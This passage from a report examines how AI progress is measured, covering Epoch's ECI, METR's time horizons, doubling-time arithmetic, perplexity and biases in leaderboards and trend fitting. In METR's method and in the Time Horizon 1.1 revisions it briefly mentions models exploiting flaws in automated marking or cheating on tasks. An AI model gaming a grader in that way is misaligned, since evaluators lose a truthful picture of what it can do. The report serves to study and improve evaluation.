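The paper's main text gives a doubling time of about five months, but its footnote does this calculation and gets about four. Five months would be correct if capability rose by 0.45 units a year, the slow end of the confidence interval. At the fast end, the doubling time is 3.4 months. This range does not include the uncertainty in 3.69.

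Small differences in capability become large differences in time horizon after the conversion. The paper extends the trend to October 2028 and gives a capability of around 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks. The formula converts 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, and 4.5, a figure that appears elsewhere in the paper, to about 2,800 hours. Only the 2,800 hours come to 17 weeks, and only if a week has 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, they would come to about 70 weeks.

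A time horizon has a true zero, so we can say that one model manages tasks twice as long as another does, but it doesn't follow that the model is twice as capable. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the update is 1.3 doublings.

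### Whether the ECI presupposes exponential growth

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It ignores release dates when it calculates the index, so the index would stop rising if developers stopped producing better models. By contrast, Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, describes the ECI as "designed to reflect exponential growth in capabilities".

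The exponential in the logistic formula relates capability to the odds of success, not to time. One extra ECI point multiplies the odds by 1.08 on WeirdML and by 1.23 on ARC-AGI, however long the point took to gain.

Naam probably has in mind the rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI presented this as an observation when it launched the index, and warns that quantities people care about need not be linear in ECI points. The formula from Ho and colleagues is consistent with the rule, since it gives one doubling per 0.19 of their units, or 4.5 to 5.5 ECI points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet links the two scales. Under the five-point rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, and every 10 months at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models without reasoning.

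An empirical rule can fail outside the range in which it was observed. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's AECI to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's original tasks could not have confirmed this estimate, because they stopped giving reliable measurements at 16 hours.

### Training compute of equal effect

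Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It has a true zero, so it offers a ratio scale: one can ask how much more compute would have produced the same improvement if training methods had stayed the same. Ho and colleagues use the formula

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. Models in one family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute, which makes it possible to estimate k. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, gave an average k of 0.168. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 0.12 units of capability.

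By this formula, a yearly gain of 0.55 units is equivalent to a 26-fold increase in compute. Better methods accounted for about 0.3 units a year, enough to reach a given capability with roughly a sixth of the compute needed a year earlier. The remaining 0.25 units would correspond to training runs using about 4.5 times as much compute each year.

The same trend now has three doubling times:

| Unit | What doubling means | Doubling time at 0.55 units a year |
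|---|---|---|
| Odds of success, on a benchmark with a slope of 1 | Twice as many successes per failure | 15 months |
| Time horizon | Tasks that take people twice as long, at the same success rate | 4.1 months |
| Equivalent training compute | The gain from twice the compute with unchanged methods | 2.5 months |

The last figure is the least certain. The three families gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, and across that range the yearly multiple of 26 could be anywhere from 16 to 98. The estimated reduction in training compute from better methods ranges from none to 50-fold a year. Direct comparisons between models can be very misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

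The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this.

### The cost of a solved task

Money also has a true zero, and the natural counterpart of doubling is halving the price of the same result. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year* converts the post's estimates into a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which means the cost halves every two and a half to three months. The commenter thinks the post overestimates progress in methods, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind and because more test questions leak over time.

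Falling costs show how quickly others catch up with an achievement, and costs can keep falling even when the frontier does not advance. A task that no model can do has no price, so a first success does not register as a fall in cost until a later model does the same task for less.

Plotting compute on a logarithmic scale can also make progress at the frontier look easier than it is. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses the charts OpenAI used to introduce its reasoning model o1. Accuracy rises steadily in these charts, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required. If ten more points take ten times the compute, going from 40% to 70% takes a thousand times as much.

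### Prediction error on text

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, a measure that doesn't use benchmarks. Language models first learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower value means better predictions.

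OpenAI measures average loss per token on its own internal code, which the models have not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability assigned to the correct token was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76, and would be about 50% for a model between 0.68 and 0.70.

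Those modest steps accompanied enormous changes in what the models could do, and OpenAI says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. The measure also misses anything that happens after this first stage of training. Reasoning before answering, for example, makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, capability rose by more than a full unit between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. The ECI chart also shows steady progress over the period when perplexity barely changed.

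Average error per token must be compared carefully between companies, because each company's software cuts text into tokens differently. A system that cuts a passage into 250 tokens with an average error of 0.8 predicts it as well as one that cuts it into 200 tokens with an average error of 1.0, since the total error is 200 in both cases. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text, cut into the same tokens, and reported an average error of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Where companies cut text differently, Microsoft suggests dividing the total error by the length of the text in bytes.

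Doubling has no clear meaning on this scale because nobody knows the floor, the lowest possible error. Part of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. If the floor were 0, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 23% of the avoidable error. The share would be 47% if the floor were 0.5 and 59% if it were 0.6. OpenAI expects improvements in perplexity to shrink near the floor while each one brings a larger increase in intelligence, so a flattening curve would not show that capability had stopped growing.

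## Using human working time as the unit

Working time, unlike prediction error, has a known zero and a meaning outside AI, because people already know how a ten-minute job differs from a day's work. METR's time horizon expresses a model's capability in minutes and hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for comparing very different tasks, and takes the clear trend in METR's results as a sign that the method measures something real.

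### How METR calculates a time horizon

In March 2025, Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR set out the method's five steps in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

1. Collect tasks that software can mark. The first version had 170, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one that takes about three seconds, the test-taker picks the shell script out of four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.
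2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks, and time them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 70.
3. Run each AI model on the same tasks several times, with tools such as a command line, and record every run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the marking.
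4. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length, and find the length at which that chance is 50%.
5. Plot the result against the model's release date on a logarithmic axis, and fit a line through the models.

The curve in the fourth step is

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function. The ECI's formula has the same form, but Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores, whereas METR measures difficulty with a stopwatch.

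Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6.

| Time the task takes people | Doublings below or above the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 below | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 1 below | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 above | 35% |
| 4 hours | 2 above | 23% |

METR estimates the horizon from the model's passes and fails. If it knew only that the model passed 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks, the 50% point would lie halfway between those two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. With real data, METR finds the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and fails most probable. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so that a family of nine similar tasks counts as three.

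A long task has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

### The first results

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025), a rise of almost twelve doublings. The line through all the frontier models gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

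The researchers trust this rate more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, so an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon. But if it doubled every horizon, the growth rate would stay the same.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR released a new version with 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the other 26.

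METR re-estimated 14 models. The table gives six of them, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
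| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Five of these six new estimates lie within the old intervals, but the trend changed because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The estimated average doubling time between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell from 6.2 months to 4.9. For all models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131 days, or 4.3 months (confidence interval 107 to 161 days). For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

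METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones. It also changed the testing software that gives models their tools and prompts, but found that this explained little of the difference. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days in both versions, partly because METR reused its old estimates for all models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. This is why people quote both seven months and four months for what looks like the same chart.

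The two rates give forecasts that differ by about a year. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of about five hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take five more doublings, which would last until autumn 2027 at 4.3 months per doubling and until late 2028 at seven months.

### Running out of long tasks

In February 2026, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in that series. In March, METR lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, after correcting a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values.

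To calculate such an interval, METR's software repeatedly draws random sets of tasks and runs from the real ones and refits the curve to each set. Some tasks appear twice in a set and others not at all. If a set contains few tasks that the model fails, the curve stays high and may not fall to 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is longer than any task METR had.

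In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, she thought this forecast was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). She still didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the longest tasks were few and many of their human times were guesses.

The shortage had already drawn criticism when the best models were weaker. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fell in the length range that mattered most for the leading models, and that most of these were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train for anyway. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. In the example with a β of 0.6, passing eight of the 14 tasks instead of seven would lengthen the horizon by almost 40% if only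 those tasks counted. The real effect is smaller because tasks of other lengths also count.

METR's staff largely accept this. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months after it came out, said that the number of tasks had been adequate at first but was becoming a problem. The author had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% better than the previous record. The additional tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 helped for a while, lowering the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but for Opus 4.6 the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate.

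METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Naam estimates from the chart that the model's 80% horizon is about four hours. By August, METR had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, though it says it lacks the capacity to test every model.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research, and includes both longer tasks and work that software cannot mark. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A horizon of 100 hours on automatically marked tasks would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model could choose what to research.

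### Equal ratios of hours are not equal steps in difficulty

Hours form a ratio scale for the length of tasks. Researchers can test whether equal ratios of hours are also equal steps in AI capability. METR's formula assumes that they are, since each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, β.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be curved. It was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,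 although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step.

To check whether the bend was real, they split the tasks into five groups, fitted their curves to four and predicted the results on the fifth. They repeated this for each group and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Their curves did better than the straight-line version on all 12, and the gain came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

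This may also explain why GPT-4's horizon changed so much in Time Horizon 1.1. When tasks near a model's horizon are about equally hard for it, a small change in its success rate moves the 50% point a long way.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's ability on an abstract scale that does not use hours. After they stretched and shifted that scale to fit METR's, the two charts were almost identical. METR's line may therefore track ability on these tasks better than it tracks how long a task a model can do. They see no reason why the relation should stay straight for longer tasks. It could flatten again between a day and a week, and a chart that assumes a straight line would not show this.

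Outside software, human time can be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. People do some spatial tasks in seconds that AI models cannot do at all. Nguyen and Fithian report that human time and AI success were only weakly related when METR tried its method on questions about videos. The METR author also found an exception within software. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI saw no relation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and the models' success. The same author estimates that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so a horizon in hours means little unless the type of task is specified.

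### Whose hours, and how METR knows them

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, accuses METR of basing its results on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people like its own researchers. METR's 2025 paper used more than 800 timed attempts. METR describes the people it hired as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They were not typical workers, but the METR author concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

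Familiarity with the code matters even more than skill. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. AI models' success on these problems matched what the contractors' times predicted. A two-hour horizon could therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the project, so METR advises readers to interpret horizons as the working time of a new hire or a freelancer.

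If everyone METR timed was three times too slow, every task length and every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would still be correct. Witkin's objection therefore weakens claims about what a model can do today much more than claims about the trend. The trend is wrong only if the error varies with task length. Kwa and colleagues suspect such an error in SWE-bench Verified, whose task times assume an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. That assumption may reduce the estimates for easier tasks more than those for hard ones. Horizons based on those estimates doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks.

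METR also excludes failed attempts when it estimates task lengths. On tasks of a minute or more, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, so nearly half were excluded. The METR author defends this on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, so counting such attempts would increase the estimated task lengths and the horizons. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would also increase task lengths, by about 25%.

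Some of the people METR timed had help from AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR allowed this on the machine-learning research tasks, which probably shortened the human times and therefore the horizons. The WeirdML analysis specifies researchers working without AI, but nobody timed any. Language models estimated how long each task would take them, and there was nothing to check the estimates against. If METR times people on new tasks in 2027 with the AI tools of 2027, those times won't be comparable to times from 2024.

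Even METR's tasks often lack measured times. Kwa and colleagues estimated 21 of them, and according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have an expert's figure. The METR author replies that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would hardly change the long-run doubling time. The arithmetic supports this. If METR's figures were right for one-minute tasks but gradually drifted to double the true length at 16 hours, the true doubling time would be only about 11% longer than the published one.

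The recent trend is much more vulnerable to errors in the estimated task times, because most of the estimates are for the longest tasks. The METR author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with observing that a consistent error in the times for those tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. For example, the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, but it would shrink to 0.3 if the tasks that METR rates at 12 hours really take six and the times for shorter tasks are correct.

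### What success at 50% or 80% means

METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. This gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but that the two grew at nearly the same rate, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days.

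According to METR, a 50% horizon of two hours means something between having an even chance on every two-hour task and always passing half of them while always failing the rest. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the remainder. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, whereas a curve based on task length alone would predict about 60%.

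This makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. It may refer to a typical task, meaning one of average difficulty for its length, or to a task picked at random from all those of that length. The two readings can agree at 50%, because the unusually easy and unusually hard tasks cancel out, but they differ at 80%. For example, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, each doubling of a task's length lowers its log-odds of success by 1.2, and tasks of equal length differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of two doublings. The model then has an 80% chance of passing a typical task of 27 minutes, but it reaches 80% on a random task only at about 14 minutes, because it almost never passes some short tasks.

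METR fits one curve to all the tasks, so its 80% horizon is the task length at which a model should succeed on a randomly chosen task 80% of the time. That figure suits a manager handing over many unfamiliar jobs. A user who has learned which jobs the model does well can rely on it for longer jobs than the published figure suggests.

The METR author says that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model starts to solve more very long tasks, the best-fitting curve may become flatter, which can reduce the model's 80% horizon even though it is no worse at short tasks. The author would prefer a more flexible curve, but METR had too few tasks to fit one for each model and wanted an easily understood method. Nguyen and Fithian got around the shortage of tasks by making all the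 models share one flexible shape, and their predictions around the 80% level were better than those of the straight-line version.

The ratio between a model's 80% and 50% horizons also depends on the shape of the curve. If a model had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, its success rate would halve each time the task grew longer by one 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon, compared with a fifth in the example with a β of 0.6.

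People would hand some work over to AI only if it succeeded at least 98% of the time. For other work, such as making a scientific breakthrough, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that any success rate above zero would be transformative. METR does not publish horizons at a 99% success rate. The METR author estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no marking errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

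### Pricing the work instead of timing it

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure in dollars that has no pass mark. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI model achieve the same improvement. The model achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, and calls this figure very uncertain.

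Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Since a faster program is always a better result, this measure has no top score, but so far it is based on a single contest. Most of the contestants' time went into ideas that did not work. METR included those hours in the cost, whereas its time horizons leave out every failed human attempt.

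## Deciding which models and scores enter the series

To turn an index's scores into a time series and fit a trend line, an analyst has to decide which models to plot, which score to use when a model has several, and what date to give each point. These decisions may leave very few points. In December 2025, Epoch AI had ECI scores for 149 models and fitted its trend to 17 of them.

### Why a series of records always rises

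The 17 models were record-holders: each scored higher than every earlier model. This rule works well for measuring how fast the frontier advances, because it leaves out small, cheap models that nobody built to set records. But a series of records can never fall, and if the scores contain any noise, it will rise even when AI isn't improving.

Suppose companies release one model after another with the same true score of 150, and measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points.

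| Models released so far | Average height of the best score above the truth, in standard deviations | Average record | Average number of records set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 150.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 152.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 153.1 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 153.7 | 3.6 |

A plot of only the record scores would show three or four points, each higher than the last, even though the twentieth model is no better than the first.

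Real models do improve, which limits the error from luck. If luck inflates every record by the same amount, the line moves up but its slope doesn't change, whereas if the number of close rivals grows, the slope becomes too steep. In the example, going from 5 rivals to 20 adds 1.4 points, or about five weeks of progress at the recent ECI pace of 14 points a year. This hardly matters over several years, but it could distort a comparison of one half-year with the next.

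In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much winning scores are inflated on real leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random sets of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranked the models on each set, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, where two entries shared the lead with 79.2%, they estimated the inflation at 0.9 percentage points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen of the 173 entries scored too close to the leaders to be told apart from them.

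If those 13 entries were equally good and their luck was independent, the best score would be about 3 points above the true score on average. The estimate is lower, probably because the entries are not equally good and tend to fail the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks helps them all. Inflation is worse on small benchmarks. It reached 3.9 points on one with 50 tasks, and halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

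Developers can add to this bias by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. To see how much a developer could gain from chance alone, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, but part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

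Several ECI records were also set by small margins. In the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record-holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, by 0.8 points, while each score had a 90% interval more than 5 points wide. GPT-5 Pro had beaten GPT-5 by only 0.3 points. Slightly different luck could have kept either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5 Pro out of the series.

### Epoch's four versions of the data

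Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeated its analysis with four versions of each dataset. Its broad conclusions were the same in all four.

| Version | What it contains | Problem it reduces | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-holders | Models that beat all earlier ones on release | Weak or cheap models pulling the line down | Lucky scores enter more easily, and periods without a record leave no points |
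| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Choosing models by their scores | Companies decide what counts as a main release |
| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day | Ignoring periods without a record | More frequent releases can look like faster progress |
| Daily interpolation | Straight lines between successive records, read off daily | The effect of release frequency | Values between records depend on a model that came later |

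A series of named releases can fall, which makes it a useful check on a series that can only rise. In the September data, for example, GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, slightly less than GPT-5's 150.

The daily maximum rises when companies release models more often, even if progress is no faster. Suppose the models inside companies improve by a steady 12 points a year. If companies release one every six months, the best public model falls up to 6 points behind the internal models before the next release, and is 3 points behind on average. With monthly releases, the average gap is half a point. Switching from half-yearly to monthly releases therefore raises the daily series by 2.5 points on average. Interpolation removes most of this effect.

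However, a series of record-holders leaves out any pause after the latest record. No model beat Claude Fable 5 between its release on June 9, 2026 and September 1, when Epoch downloaded the data, and those 12 weeks did not affect the fitted line. From GPT-5 to Fable 5, the record rose at 14.9 points a year. If the period is extended to September 1, the rate is 11.7. The 14.9 figure is probably too high because the period ends on the day of a jump, and 11.7 may be too low because the period ends during a wait of unknown length. On September 1, the record was almost 3 points below Epoch's extended trend line, but still within the 90% interval around it.

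### One company or the whole industry

A company that is catching up improves faster than the industry's frontier does. The September data give these figures for May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and June 9, 2026:

| | Best score, May 2025 | Best score, June 2026 | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 143.0 | 162.5 | 18.5 |
| Whole industry | 147.1 | 162.5 | 14.7 |

Anthropic started 4 points behind and finished with the record score, which accounts for the whole difference. A single company's series is the right one for testing whether that company has sped up, for example because it uses its own AI in research, but it can't measure how fast the industry's frontier is advancing.

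### Which date to use

Analysts usually date a model by its public release, because companies seldom announce when they finished training it. A constant delay between the two dates would not affect the slope, but a shrinking delay makes progress look faster. Suppose scores rise 12 points over a year of training dates, while the delay falls from six months to three. The releases then span only nine months, so the measured rate is 16 points a year instead of 12.

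Confusing two versions of a model can also give a score the wrong date. In December 2025, Epoch's data had a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The September 2026 data list two versions, one from May 2024 with a score of 127.2 and one from September 2024 with a score of 132.7. The old entry apparently combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date. As a result, the model became a record-holder four months too early, only about six weeks after the change of pace that Epoch estimated in its December fit.

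Unreleased models are even harder to date. METR's chart includes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested two versions under that name. Only the newer one completed both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. A series can be limited to public models, to show what people can use, or include private ones, to show what developers can build. Either approach can be consistent, but adding private models only at the recent end will bend the line upwards, a possibility that matters for Anthropic's AECI.

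METR can't test every model and gives priority to those it is assessing for risk. If it skips a model that would have set a record, the advance appears only when it tests a later model, so the trend seems to pause and then jump.

### One model, many scores

A model's score also depends on how testers run the model. They choose how long it may reason, which tools it has, how many attempts it gets and how much money it may spend. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that Xu and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.2% with each of two sets of supporting software and 76.8% with a third.

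*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured the effect of giving six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual. The table shows the average gain across the models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
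| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The researchers also counted a problem as solved once any of a model's submitted answers was correct, so their curves, like a series of record scores, can never fall as the budget grows.

On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers raised scores by 9.3 points without feedback, and by 25.2 points when the testers told the models whether they had been right.

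Spending affects the trend because newer models make better use of extra money. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most later models did. A low fixed budget hides part of the newer models' advantage and makes progress look too slow. If testers give each generation a larger budget than the last, some of the rise in scores comes from the extra money. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at the same wide range of budgets.

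METR (2026), in a note from July, discusses three ways of reducing a curve of score against spending to one number:

- The score at a fixed budget is easy to compare, but it can mislead if the curve is still rising at that point.
- The score at the plateau, where more money stops helping, comes closer to what the model can do. Some models never reach a plateau within any budget that testers can afford.
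- The cost of reaching a fixed score is undefined for models that cannot reach it, and new models often solve tasks that older ones could not solve at any price.

To capture the upper end of what each model can do, Epoch takes the model's highest score on each benchmark across reasoning-effort levels and hosting companies, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. This avoids penalising a model for a bad setting, but it again favours lucky scores. If five settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 2 percentage points, the highest score would be 2.3 points too high on average. Recent models often come with several effort levels, while older ones usually had none, so this bias probably grows over time.

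METR guards against this bias by choosing a model's tools and prompts on a small set of practice tasks and then measuring the model on different tasks, so a setting that did well on the practice tasks by luck has no advantage when the model is measured.

The amount of computation used per answer can even determine which models hold the records. Five of the 13 reasoning models in Epoch's September trend are "pro" versions of OpenAI models, which use more computation than the standard versions. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3.0 points higher than GPT-5.5, which was released the same day. The frontier takes two and a half months to rise that much.

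Some scores also come from the models' developers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and says that Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the problem. Of the 59 benchmarks in the current index, 14 rely on developers' reports. Most of those 14 are older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, so selective reporting may affect the early part of the series more than the recent part.

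### Carrying measurement error into the trend

An ordinary line fit treats every score as exact and estimates the slope's uncertainty only from the points' scatter around the line. This works badly for the ECI because its scores share some of their errors.

If each of the 13 reasoning record-holders had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, these errors alone would make the slope uncertain by about 0.8 points a year. Adding models would reduce that uncertainty. But if an error in the distance between the two anchor models had stretched the whole scale by 10%, the points would lie as close to the line as before, and the slope would be 14 points a year instead of 12.7. Adding models wouldn't correct this, because they would all be on the same stretched scale.

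The remedy is to repeat the whole analysis many times with different plausible scores. In September, Epoch fitted the trend in 500 resampled versions of the index and used the spread of the slopes to estimate the uncertainty in the rate. Its December analysis also reselected the record-holders in each repetition, which matters because a small change in the scores can remove one model from the series and admit another.

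The resulting forecasts have wide, lopsided intervals. For January 1, 2027, the September trend gives an ECI of 170 for the next record-holder, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176.

Repeating the analysis cannot reveal a mistake that every repetition contains. In a March note, METR (2026) explains that its regularization error tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made growth look too fast. Correcting the error reduced recent estimates by up to 20%, or about six weeks of growth at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

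METR's intervals also don't account for errors in task lengths. The note estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where there was no timed success, staff estimated the length, and the note puts 80% of those estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated lengths are therefore likely to include some that METR overestimated, just as the top of a leaderboard includes models that got lucky. One rough correction would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but anything from no change to a 60% reduction is plausible. Since the error mainly affects the most capable models, it would also make the trend too steep.

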